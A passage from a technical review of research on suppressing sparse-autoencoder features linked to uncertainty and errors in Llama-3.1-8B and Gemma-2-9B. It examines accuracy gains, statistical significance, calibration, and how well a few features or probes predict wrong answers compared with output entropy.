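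Another intervention on the same model did have an effect. Basu and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for recognised and missed hazards and added it at layer 23. At the highest strength, the model recognised 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed and lost 4 of the 65 it had recognised. At a tenth of that strength, it gained 5 and lost 5, while with a random direction it gained 7. A null result from one intervention therefore doesn't rule out an effect from another. However, the gain may not reflect better judgement, because a model that flagged hazards more readily in every case would also miss fewer of them.

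One obstacle to correcting errors by steering is that errors differ from each other. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that, for medical questions, activations varied two to four times as much within a group of answers as between the averages of the groups. Even shifting activations by the known difference between the averages brought only 58% of cases in one failure group closer to the correct group. The researchers also consider that correct reasoning may depend on the same direction, so changing it could do damage.

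*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a similar problem with errors in reasoning. Its probes detected corrupted reasoning with an AUROC above 0.91, even for types of error excluded from their training, but no single intervention worked best for every type. The intervention that worked best on wrong units did more harm than good on percentages taken of the wrong base. The researchers suggest predicting the type of error first, then choosing the intervention to match. Patel and colleagues treat all confident errors as one group, so a feature that contributes to only one kind of error would have little effect on their average.

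## What suppressing confounded features changes

Patel and colleagues describe confounded features as "detrimental to output quality". When they suppressed a screened set of these features, both Llama and Gemma answered slightly more questions correctly and became much more confident.

### Screening and joint suppression

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take up to five confounded features per layer, as for the other categories. This gives 102 in Llama and 198 in Gemma.
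2. Suppress each feature on its own while the model answers the discovery half of MMLU.
3. Keep the feature if accuracy does not fall and mean entropy does. In Llama, 55 features pass (54%), and in Gemma 39 do (20%).
4. Suppress all the remaining features at once while the model answers the validation half.

Within one layer, joint suppression subtracts the contribution of every selected feature, so x′ = x − Σ zᵢdᵢ. Across layers, the effects do not simply add up, because suppressing a feature in layer 10 changes the activation that reaches layer 20, and a feature there may no longer have the strength it had when tested alone. Two features may also substitute for each other, so that removing both does damage even though removing either one does not. Suppressing a set of features together could therefore lower accuracy even if each one passed screening.

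Some features probably pass by luck, since a feature with no real effect on accuracy has at least an even chance of not lowering it on the discovery half. The separate validation half keeps these features from inflating the final result.

### Results on the validation half

| Model | Features suppressed | Accuracy | Mean entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| | Random, screened | 61.96% | 0.818 |
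| | 55 confounded, screened | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| | Random, screened | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| | 39 confounded, screened | 67.85% | 0.278 |

Suppressing confounded features raised Llama's accuracy by 1.10 percentage points and Gemma's by 0.20. It cut Llama's entropy by 75%, the figure Patel and colleagues give in their abstract, and Gemma's by 47%. Llama's entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205 nats, which is equivalent to going from about 2.3 equally likely options to about 1.2.

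As a control, they suppressed randomly chosen features, matching the number in each layer and applying the same screening rule. They chose only active features because suppressing dead ones does nothing. Compared with no suppression, Llama got three or four more answers right and Gemma got one fewer, so suppressing a random screened set of the same size does not reproduce the results for confounded features.

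The random features used as a control are not matched to the confounded features in how often or how strongly they are active. On average, 0.15% of the features in a Llama Scope SAE are active on a given input. If the 55 random features were active that rarely, at least one of them would be active on at most 8% of questions, and suppressing them would have no effect on the rest. Features drawn only from active ones will be active more often than that, but Patel and colleagues don't report how often. Confounded features have to be active often enough to differ significantly between groups of answers, so suppressing them may well affect many more questions.

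Other researchers have used controls that match the size of the intervention. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes one that adds random features to a set until their combined contribution to the residual stream has about the same norm as that of the target features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares single-token features with random features of similar strength at the same positions in the text. Suppressing the single-token features damaged the logits more, even among the weakest quarter, so strength alone could not explain the difference. Such a control would show whether Llama's entropy fell so much because the features were confounded or because they made up a large part of the activation.

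The 63 screened uncertainty features are a stricter comparison than random features because they also track uncertainty and passed the same kind of screening. Suppressing them together lowered Llama's entropy by 0.38 nats, 61% of the 0.62-nat drop from suppressing the confounded features, with little change in accuracy. Suppressing features that aren't confounded can therefore also lower entropy substantially. The two sets differ more clearly in accuracy, which rose 1.10 points when the confounded features were suppressed, although Patel and colleagues don't give the exact change for the uncertainty features.

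### How much of the category is detrimental

Patel and colleagues also tried two looser screening rules on Llama's 102 confounded features:

| Rule for keeping a feature | Features kept | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy does not fall and entropy falls | 55 | +1.10 | −0.619 |
| Accuracy does not fall | 59 | +1.18 | −0.618 |
| Entropy falls | 86 | −10.78 | −0.603 |

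The number of features kept under each rule reveals how the 102 features behaved when suppressed one at a time on the discovery half:

| | Entropy fell | Entropy did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy did not fall | 55 | 4 |
| Accuracy fell | 31 | 12 |

Suppressing any one of 43 features (42%) therefore lowered accuracy. Some of those losses may be due to chance, but the joint results show that many are not. Suppressing the 55 features above the lower left cell gained about 77 right answers, but suppressing the 31 features in that cell as well led to a net loss of about 757. The harm that Patel and colleagues attribute to confounded features comes from a screened subset, and the category also contains features that the model relies on to answer correctly.

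In Gemma, 159 of the 198 candidates failed at least one of the two criteria. Patel and colleagues don't say how many lowered accuracy.

The "essential" uncertainty features also differ less from the "detrimental" confounded features than the labels suggest. Patel and colleagues base "essential" mainly on the single features whose suppression lowered accuracy most, and "detrimental" on a set selected because suppressing it didn't lower accuracy. In Llama, 39% of the uncertainty features they tested met that same criterion, compared with 54% of the confounded ones, so both categories include some features that the model needs and some that it doesn't.

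Entropy fell by about 0.6 nats under all three rules, although accuracy differed by 12 points between the best and worst rules. Patel and colleagues explain that suppressing some features concentrates probability on wrong answers. They conclude that screening depends mainly on the accuracy criterion. The nearly identical results for 55 and 59 features support this conclusion.

### Could the accuracy gain be chance?

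The gains amount to about 77 more correct answers out of 7,021 for Llama and 14 for Gemma. Their statistical significance depends on how many answers changed in total. Llama's gain would be very unlikely to be due to chance if suppression corrected 77 answers and spoiled none, but the same net gain would not be significant if it corrected 1,077 and spoiled 1,000.

McNemar's test makes this precise. Let b be the number of answers that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. If suppression has no systematic effect on accuracy, each of these changes is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

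(b − c)² / (b + c)

and it exceeds 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time. Questions that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, do not enter the formula. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a one-sided version of this test for checking whether a modified language model has become less accurate. They point out that treating the two accuracy figures as independent overstates the uncertainty, because both come from the same questions.

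Patel and colleagues report neither b nor c, but the net gain is enough to calculate how many answers could have changed before it stops being significant. Llama's net gain of 77 answers is significant at the 5% level only if at most about 1,540 answers (77² / 3.84, or 22% of the questions) changed between right and wrong. For Gemma's net gain of 14, the limit is about 51 answers (14² / 3.84), or 0.7% of the questions.

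Flip rates from other modifications of Llama-3.1-8B give an idea of which rates are likely. Kübler and colleagues measured them on six benchmarks, mostly with the instruction-tuned version. The p-values below are calculated by applying each of their rates to the 7,021 MMLU questions and using the two-sided test.

| Modification | Answers that flipped | p-value for a gain of 77 | p-value for a gain of 14 |
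|---|---|---|---|
| None (a second run) | 1.3% | below 0.001 | 0.14 |
| 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 8.7% | 0.002 | 0.57 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Pruned and distilled base model | 21.0% | 0.045 | 0.72 |

Llama's gain is significant at all of these rates, even the one for a model with many of its weights removed, so it is probably real. Gemma's gain is not significant at any of them, including the rate for running the same model twice. Those reruns differ because of rounding errors, which can accumulate over a long answer, so the rate for single-letter answers is probably lower.

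Gemma's gain could still be significant if suppression changed very few answers. This is possible because an intervention can greatly lower entropy without changing the order of the options. Without counts of how many answers suppression corrected and how many it made wrong, the evidence for a gain in Gemma is weak.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that one method of compressing models to 4 bits flipped 8% to 16% of MMLU answers, usually with little change in overall accuracy. They conclude that two tendencies roughly cancel out. Random disturbance would be expected to lower accuracy, because a wrong answer can change to another wrong one. But wrong answers also change more often, because models tend to have a smaller lead for their top option when they are wrong. In Llama 2 70B, the average lead was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones,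 and the compression changed 5.0% of right answers and 13.2% of wrong ones.

Similar net gains can also come from changing very different numbers of answers. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, raised the MMLU accuracy of Gemma-2 2B from 52.2% to 55.5% by adding the directions of SAE features whose strength correlated with right answers. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, reached 55.8%. They report that 21% of the answers changed by steering got worse, compared with 41% for fine-tuning. If those percentages count only changes between right and wrong, steering flipped about 6% of all answers and fine-tuning about 20%.

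Llama's gain is significant if no more than about 47% of the changed answers went from right to wrong, and Gemma's if no more than about 36% did. Patel and colleagues could show whether each gain is significant by publishing how many answers changed in each direction for each model.

### Transfer to other benchmarks

Patel and colleagues also tested whether features found and screened on one benchmark work on another, without repeating the search or screening on the new benchmark. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions, and RACE tests comprehension of longer passages.

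| Model | Features from | Tested on | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | +0.81 | −0.495 |
| | MMLU | RACE | +0.70 | −0.455 |
| | RACE | MMLU | +0.75 | −0.245 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | +0.23 | −0.102 |
| | MMLU | RACE | +0.63 | −0.291 |
| | RACE | MMLU | +0.16 | −0.040 |

Accuracy rose and entropy fell in all six tests. If each accuracy change were a coin toss, the probability of six rises would be 1 in 64, but the tests are not independent because each model's MMLU features appear in two of them. The evidence for a real effect is stronger for Llama, whose accuracy gains are all at least 0.70 points.

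Some of the gains amount to very few questions. ARC-Challenge has 2,590 questions in total, so the gains there are at most about 21 more right answers for Llama and six for Gemma. By McNemar's test, a net gain of 21 is significant only if at most about 115 answers switched between right and wrong, and a net gain of six only if at most nine did.

Suppressing confounded features raises Llama's accuracy on MMLU by 0.75 points when the features come from RACE and by 1.10 points when they come from MMLU itself. The RACE features therefore produce about two-thirds of the accuracy gain but only 40% of the entropy reduction, so the size of the entropy reduction is a poor guide to the gain in accuracy.

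Gemma's features from RACE transferred weakly. Patel and colleagues report that their mean effect size was 0.24, compared with 0.44 for the features from MMLU, and suggest that the SAEs may be partly responsible, though they could not isolate the cause. Suppressing Gemma's MMLU features, however, produced a larger gain on RACE (0.63 points) than on the validation half of MMLU (0.20 points).

These results make it unlikely that the features only reflect quirks of MMLU, at least in Llama. But all three benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so the features may affect how the model handles that format. A model that favours one answer letter would score higher if suppression reduced that bias, without getting any better at science or reading comprehension. Patel and colleagues don't report which letters the models chose before and after suppression, and the transfer tests have no random control.

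The CorrSteer experiments suggest that the effect of steering depends on the task format. Many of the features that Cho and colleagues selected on multiple-choice tasks were related to structured output. Steering with features chosen on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, raised Gemma-2 2B's MMLU accuracy by 1.6 to 2.5 points, although the two benchmarks share little subject matter. Steering made almost no difference on SimpleQA, where the model must produce short facts without answer options. Cho and colleagues conclude that their method amplifies existing behaviour and does not add knowledge.

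Suppression could also have effects that none of these benchmarks detect. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) added the directions of 300 SAE features, one at a time, to each of four models as they processed ordinary text. Duan measured how consistent each feature's effect was and how many features in a later layer it disturbed, then tried to predict both from statistics gathered beforehand.

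In Llama-3.1-8B, Duan found that features predicted to be clean disturbed fewer later features than those predicted to be messy, but did not have more consistent effects. The benefit of choosing features this way became less stable when Duan replaced the 32,768-feature SAEs with larger ones. Patel and colleagues' screening rule considers only accuracy and entropy on MMLU, so suppressing a feature that passes could still disrupt the model's behavior on other text.

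### Lower entropy without better answers

Entropy can fall without the model's answers improving. In the entropy-neuron example, logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 gave a top probability of 0.61 and an entropy of 1.05 nats. Doubling the logits leaves the model's answer unchanged but raises the top probability to 0.85 and lowers the entropy to 0.51. Tripling them also leaves the answer unchanged and lowers the entropy to 0.22, close to Llama's mean after suppression.

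This works for any set of logits that are not all equal. Multiplying logits by a constant c is the same as dividing them by a temperature τ = 1/c. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) derives how entropy responds to temperature:

dH/dτ = Var(a) / τ³

where Var(a) is the variance of the unscaled logits, weighted by the probabilities at that temperature. The derivation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens, but it holds for any softmax. A variance is never negative, so lowering the temperature always lowers entropy unless the logits are identical. In the example, the variance at τ = 1 is 0.58, so lowering the temperature by 0.1 cuts entropy by about 0.06 nats.

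Sharpening can make the probabilities less accurate. If the original probabilities in the example were calibrated, the average log loss (the negative log of the probability given to the right answer) would be 1.05. Doubling would halve the entropy but raise the average loss to 1.27, because the loss grows more on questions where the top option is wrong than it shrinks on the others.

Suppressing confounded features in Llama did more than sharpen the output distribution, because it also changed accuracy. But accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points, while mean entropy fell by 75%, so most of the fall in entropy could come from sharpening on questions where the answer stayed the same.

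The experiment lacks a control for this. A researcher could take Llama without any suppression and multiply its answer logits by a single constant, chosen on the discovery half to bring mean entropy to about 0.205. Its accuracy on the validation half would still be 61.91%, and its log loss could be compared with the suppressed model's. If the suppressed model had the lower log loss, suppression would have moved probability towards the right answers. If the two were about the same, the fall in entropy would be no more useful than a change of temperature.

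Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, where their fine-tuning method produced sharper probabilities than a rival method. To check whether sharpness explained its better scores, they multiplied the rival model's logits by 1.099, which gave both models the same mean entropy on 998 separate examples. The rival's score on mathematics problems rose from 49.6% to 52.0%, compared with 54.6% for the new method. Sharpening therefore closed 48% of the gap on mathematics, and it closed 45% on programming tasks. Sharpening could raise the scores because the models drew their answers at random from the probabilities, whereas Patel and colleagues always take the top letter, which sharpening doesn't change.

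The result of such a control can depend on whether the researcher sharpens the distribution over individual tokens or over complete answers. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), reinforcement learning raises sampled accuracy by 13.5 points. Scaling the logits of individual tokens accounts for 1.6 of those points, while sharpening the distribution over complete answers predicts 10.2. The two methods are equivalent when the answer is one of four letters, because each answer is one token. Raising the four probabilities to a power and rescaling them to sum to one is the same as multiplying their logits by that power.

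### The cost in calibration

Patel and colleagues don't report calibration, but the bounds below, calculated from their published figures, show that Llama is badly overconfident on average when its confounded features are suppressed.

Entropy is the average of log(1/pᵢ), weighted by the probabilities. No option has a smaller value of log(1/pᵢ) than the most probable one, so the average can't be smaller than log(1/p_max). Rearranging gives

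p_max ≥ e^(−H)

For each question, the top probability is at least e^(−H), where H is the entropy. The same bound holds for the means, because e^(−H) is convex and so its average over many questions is at least its value at the mean entropy. The mean entropy is 0.205, so the mean top probability is at least e^(−0.205), or 81%. Accuracy is 63%, so the model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy by at least 18 points. Its expected calibration error is therefore at least 0.18, because the average of the absolute gaps within bins can't be smaller than the overall gap.

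A similar argument gives an upper limit. For a given top probability, entropy is highest when the other three options share the rest equally, so a given entropy also limits how high the top probability can be. Together, the two limits are:

| Model | Suppression | Mean top probability | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 44% to 76% | 61.9% | −18.0 to +13.7 |
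| | 55 features | 81% to 96% | 63.0% | +18.4 to +33.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59% to 87% | 67.7% | −8.7 to +19.4 |
| | 39 features | 76% to 94% | 67.9% | +7.8 to +26.5 |

In Llama, the gap between average confidence and accuracy must have widened. It was at most 18.0 points in either direction before suppression and at least 18.4 points afterwards. Average confidence rose by at least five points, and possibly by much more, while accuracy rose by 1.1 points. Gemma is also overconfident after suppression, by at least 7.8 points, but the bounds on its gap are too wide to show whether it grew.

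For a user who relies on the probabilities to spot errors, this matters more than 77 extra right answers. At 63% accuracy, Llama with the confounded features suppressed still gets about 2,600 of the 7,021 questions wrong, and it must give many of those wrong answers with high confidence. Describing the 75% fall in entropy as an improvement in output quality would therefore be misleading.

By contrast, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that suppressing a direction linked to overconfidence improved the calibration of the confidence that models state in words, across six combinations of model and dataset. In most of them, calibration improved up to a moderate suppression strength, then leveled off or got worse. Patel and colleagues tested only complete suppression of the confounded features. Halving the features' strength, for example, might keep some of the accuracy gain with less harm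 to calibration.

Accuracy and calibration can also improve together. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) trained a probe on a model's activations to predict how far the probability of each answer option was from its ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. They corrected the model's probabilities by the predicted amounts. On 2,800 held-out MMLU questions, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.2%, and its expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.033.

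Miao and colleagues had much less success with SAE features. Suppressing 300 of them one at a time changed calibration error by an average of only 0.0001. Steering with the 128 that had seemed most useful lowered accuracy by 0.12 points and raised calibration error by 0.0014. They attribute the difference to information about correctness being spread over many features, each carrying too little to matter. They trained their own SAEs and chose features by different criteria, so their results don't contradict the gain in Llama. But their probe learned from the correct answers how much confidence to assign each option, while the screening rule of Patel and colleagues favours lower entropy whether or not the added confidence is justified.

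## Predicting errors from a few features

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use confounded features to predict which of its answers are wrong. Patel and colleagues found that three of these features predict Llama's errors almost as well as output entropy. They measured this without suppression and did not test how well the model's outputs predict errors once suppression has made it more confident.

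### Error prediction after suppression

A fall in mean entropy is not enough to determine whether errors have become easier or harder to predict, because AUROC depends on how the answers rank by entropy. That ranking can stay the same, improve or worsen as the mean falls. In the invented example below, a model gets three questions right and two wrong, and its mean entropy falls by 75%, as Llama's did.

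| | Entropy of right answers | Entropy of wrong answers | Mean | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 0.20, 0.40, 0.88 | 0.72, 1.20 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| After: all fall by 75% | 0.05, 0.10, 0.22 | 0.18, 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| After: right answers fall most | 0.01, 0.05, 0.09 | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| After: wrong answers fall most | 0.06, 0.18, 0.36 | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

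Llama's average confidence after suppression exceeds its accuracy by at least 18 points, but its confidence could still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) describes models whose answer probabilities are too high or too low but still rank right answers above wrong ones.

Suppressing confounded features might worsen the ranking. These features are more active when the model is uncertain or wrong, so suppressing them probably lowers entropy most on the questions the model is most likely to get wrong. That would narrow the entropy gap between wrong and right answers.

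Training that makes a model more accurate can have a similar effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, trained three models to answer factual questions correctly, with no reward for expressing doubt. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's confidence signals, such as the log-probability of its answer, often became much worse at ranking answers. A probe refitted to the trained model's activations held up better. This is only an analogy, because training changes all of a model's weights, but it shows that a model's errors can become harder to detect from its outputs as it becomes more accurate.

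In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) intervened on whole components of eight models, for example by setting a layer's output to zero. They also trained a probe to predict how often each model would answer a question correctly. The interventions that changed accuracy mostly changed the probe's prediction too, so the researchers concluded that the same parts of the network produce both answers and uncertainty. This doesn't show how the interventions affect AUROC, because a probe's predictions can fall along with accuracy and still rank the answers badly. Layers are also much coarser than SAE features, and one layer can contain separate features for uncertainty and error.

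Patel and colleagues could answer the question with their existing data by suppressing the confounded features and calculating the AUROC of output entropy on the validation half.

### Three features at layer 18

Patel and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the three categories of features at every layer. Those trained on pure incorrectness features stayed near chance. At layer 16, confounded features predicted correctness better than either pure category, with an AUROC of 0.749. At layer 18, three confounded features reached 0.787. Output entropy alone reached 0.805.

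Entropy, the study's measure of uncertainty, is the best predictor of correctness in the study. Entropy's lead of 0.018 in AUROC is probably not due to chance, since with about 7,000 answers the standard error of each AUROC is roughly 0.005.

Patel and colleagues chose layer 18 because it had the highest AUROC, but they don't say which half of the questions they measured it on. The AUROCs they plot by layer come from the validation half. If they chose the layer from that plot, they used the same questions to select the classifier and to test it. The resulting bias is probably small, because even if all 32 layers were equally good and their measured AUROCs varied independently, the highest would exceed its true value by only about 0.01.

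They also report that a classifier trained on confounded features from MMLU works on ARC-Challenge without retraining, but give no AUROC. Other correctness classifiers often transfer badly. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, the average AUROC on three other question sets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across models. However, ARC-Challenge is much closer to MMLU than those question sets are to TruthfulQA.

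### Withholding doubtful answers

A system can use such a classifier to abstain, or withhold an answer, when the estimated probability that the answer is correct falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system still answers. Patel and colleagues tested five thresholds with the three features at layer 18. For comparison, they gave the model a fifth option, "I don't know". The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

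| Rule | Coverage | Accuracy | Answers withheld | Withheld but right | Withheld and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 89.6% | 65.98% | 728 | 195 | 533 |
| 0.40 | 76.8% | 70.96% | 1,632 | 523 | 1,109 |
| 0.50 | 64.4% | 75.90% | 2,499 | 915 | 1,584 |
| 0.60 | 52.8% | 81.29% | 3,312 | 1,332 | 1,980 |
| 0.70 | 42.8% | 86.55% | 4,018 | 1,748 | 2,270 |
| "I don't know" | 91.2% | 63.67% | 619 | 271 | 348 |

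At the 0.60 threshold highlighted in the abstract, accuracy rises from 62% to 81%. The system withholds 74% of the errors, but also 31% of the right answers. About 1,330 (40%) of the 3,312 answers it withholds are right.

Much of the gain in accuracy comes from answering fewer questions. If e is the error rate over all questions, c is coverage and g is the share of withheld answers that are wrong, the error rate among the remaining answers is

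(e − (1 − c)g) / c

At the 0.60 threshold, the model answers 52.8% of the questions (c = 0.528), and 59.8% of the answers it withholds are wrong (g = 0.598). This lowers the error rate among the answers it gives from 0.381 (e) to 0.187. Withholding answers at random would make g equal to e and leave the error rate at 0.381. If g stayed at 0.598 but coverage were 89.6%, the error rate would fall only to 0.356. Zhang and colleagues, who use an equivalent formula, therefore compare methods only at the same coverage.

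This matters for the comparison with the "I don't know" option, which raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while the classifier raised it by 19.4 points at a threshold of 0.60. The model withheld only 619 answers when given that option, so the closest comparison is with the classifier at a threshold of 0.30, where the classifier leads by 2.3 points. If the classifier withheld 619 answers with the same share of errors as at 0.30, its accuracy would be about 65.3%, a lead of 1.6 points. The counts for "I don't know" assume that adding the option didn't change the model's other answers. The option is also a weak baseline, because Llama-3.1-8B is a base model that Meta did not train to follow instructions or to say "I don't know".

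Patel and colleagues don't report results for a more important baseline, withholding the answers with the highest output entropy. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.787 would give an accuracy of about 81% at 52.8% coverage, which matches the classifier's result. An AUROC of 0.805 would give about 82%, so entropy would do slightly better than the three features, without an SAE or any training.

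That estimate is rough, because two scores with similar AUROCs can perform differently at a particular coverage. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) plots accuracy against coverage for output entropy on MMLU. In one example with a small Qwen model, accuracy on the 20% of questions with the lowest entropy was fairly close to accuracy on all questions. With a score that used a second, larger model, accuracy at the same coverage was close to 100%.

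The abstention figures also show that the classifier is reasonably well calibrated. Llama got about 27% of questions right when the classifier's estimate was below 0.30, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was 36%, 45%, 51% and 59% in the next four bands, each 0.10 wide, and 87% for estimates of 0.70 or higher.

The classifier must give the same score to every question on which all three features are inactive, so those questions all fall into one band. The largest band has 3,003 questions, so at least 4,018 questions (57% of the total) have one or more active features. The most common of the three features must therefore be active on at least 19% of questions, compared with an average of 0.15% for Llama Scope features. The predictor thus relies on at least one very common feature, perhaps similar to the dense features that Sun and colleagues linked to output entropy in Gemma 2 2B.

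### Few features or many

Other evidence suggests that information about correctness is spread over many features. Cho and colleagues examined a published SAE with 24,576 features for GPT-2 small, using right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA. After correction for multiple tests, 307 features correlated with correctness. Each explained less than 6% of its variance, whereas linear probes explained more than 35%.

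This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The SAE came from layer 6, the deepest layer for which they had one, while GPT-2's best probe was at the last layer. Halfway through the network, their probe had an AUROC of 0.704. If its scores followed normal distributions, that would correspond to about 13% of the variance. By the same conversion, the best single feature would have an AUROC of about 0.64. A full probe still does better at that depth, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 35% and 6%.

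Cho and colleagues also found that probes needed only two to eight directions in activation space. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe restricted to two directions had an AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.890 for one restricted to 32, because the extra directions mostly added noise. Even a signal in so few directions can involve many SAE features, since each direction can be a weighted sum of thousands of them.

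Small sets of features or neurons can also predict errors well without being the only ones that do. *H-Neurons* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts hallucinations, or made-up answers, from all of a model's neurons but gives most of them a weight of zero. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) retested this method. The few neurons with nonzero weights were highly predictive, and suppressing them changed accuracy more than suppressing random ones. But they represented larger groups of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets.

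The three features at layer 18 may be representatives in the same sense. A researcher could check by training a new classifier on the layer's other features. Patel and colleagues don't report a probe on the full activation at layer 18 either, so it is unclear how much of the available information the three features capture. *HalluSAE* (2026) uses 100 features from a dictionary of about 131,000 and reports better hallucination detection than earlier methods, so a small share of a dictionary can be enough, though three features is far fewer than 100.

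### Probes against output confidence

Three features fall slightly short of output entropy at predicting errors. In several recent comparisons, even a probe on the full activation barely beat output entropy.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote four versions of each physics problem that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory. They trained a probe to predict whether the detail would substantially lower the model's probability for the right answer, so the label reflects unstable confidence rather than correctness. The comparison is unusually careful because they also trained a classifier on token entropy with the same labels and scored both on the same resampled problems.

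Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (*A Heckler in the Hidden State*, 2026) compared several attempts at the same programming problem, so a score that only tracked problem difficulty would not succeed. One model they used, DiffuCoder, is a diffusion language model, which fills in and revises a whole text over several steps instead of writing one token after another.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used trivia questions and semantic entropy. They calculated semantic entropy by sampling several answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning and taking the entropy over the groups.

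| Study | Model | Probe AUROC | Output measure | Its AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.760 | Fitted token entropy | 0.727 |
| Miglani and colleagues | DiffuCoder-7B | 0.842 | Token entropy | 0.838 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.677 | Log-probability | 0.703 |
| Phillips and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | Semantic entropy | 0.884 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 0.888 | Semantic entropy | 0.844 |
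| | Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | Semantic entropy | 0.752 |
| | Ministral 8B | 0.750 | Semantic entropy | 0.823 |

The probe does better in three rows, worse in three and equally well in one. Its lead in the physics study has a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141, so it could easily be due to chance. The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 19 problems. Both studies also reported the probe's best layer without testing that choice on separate data, which favours the probe.

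Probes look much better when compared with weaker baselines. A classifier that used only the words of the physics problems had an AUROC of 0.651, and the probe beat it by 0.11, compared with 0.03 for the stronger baseline. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, adding hidden states to log-probabilities raised AUROC from 0.530 to 0.683. When the baseline also included features of the question, the gain shrank to 0.053 and its interval included zero.

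Probes have a clear advantage over self-judgement when models are confidently wrong. Cho and colleagues compared a classifier on Qwen2-7B's activations with the model's self-judgement, measured by the probability it gave to "Yes". On three ordinary question sets, both had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.97. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the classifier reached 0.929 and self-judgement 0.477.

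Combining the two kinds of signal can therefore be better than choosing one. In the study by Phillips and colleagues, many of Qwen3 4B's answers had a semantic entropy of almost zero, and some of them were wrong. The probe gave these answers a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. Across the study's models and three datasets, a classifier using both entropy and the probe generally beat entropy alone. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, abstaining based on entropy alone could not bring the error rate below 15% without withholding nearly every answer, whereas the combination could. The benefit was least reliable on the hardest medical questions. The researchers also fitted the probe and the combination on the same data, which slightly inflates the combination's measured performance.

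The same test would show whether the three features improve error prediction in Llama beyond output entropy alone. A researcher could fit a classifier to the features and entropy together and check whether its AUROC exceeds 0.805, especially among confident answers.

### Predicting errors early

Patel and colleagues point out that output entropy requires a full pass through the model, whereas their classifier needs only the layers up to 18. This saves little computation on a multiple-choice question. Stopping at layer 18 skips about 40% of the layers, and only when the system withholds an answer, since the model has to finish the pass to give one.

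The saving is much larger when answers are long. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe on the last token of a programming task, before the model writes any code. The probe predicted whether the program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for predictions based on prompt length. A system could use such a score to send a task to a stronger model without first generating a failed attempt.

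Errors can also be predicted partway through a response. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* examined 412 responses that had not stated an answer within their first 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states up to that point predicted, with an AUROC of 0.758, whether the eventual answer would be correct, although only 45 of the responses were wrong.

Token entropy can sometimes provide such an early warning, but semantic entropy can't, because it requires several complete answers. In the physics study, Mishra and colleagues calculated token entropy from the model's prediction for the first token after the prompt, in the same forward pass that supplied the probe's activations.

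## Do correctness signals follow the truth or the model's own confidence?

A probe can predict errors well without containing any information specific to error, because it may only be measuring the model's confidence, which usually agrees with the truth. The argument that correctness signals are nothing more than this has four steps:

1. Whether an answer is correct depends on a fact outside the model, such as which city is the capital of Australia.
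2. When a model answers, it has only its weights and the prompt, and it computes every activation from these.
3. The cues available to it, such as how familiar a name is or how strongly the alternatives compete, also determine its confidence.
4. A signal that separates right from wrong answers must therefore consist of the same cues as confidence, so it is probably a confidence signal.

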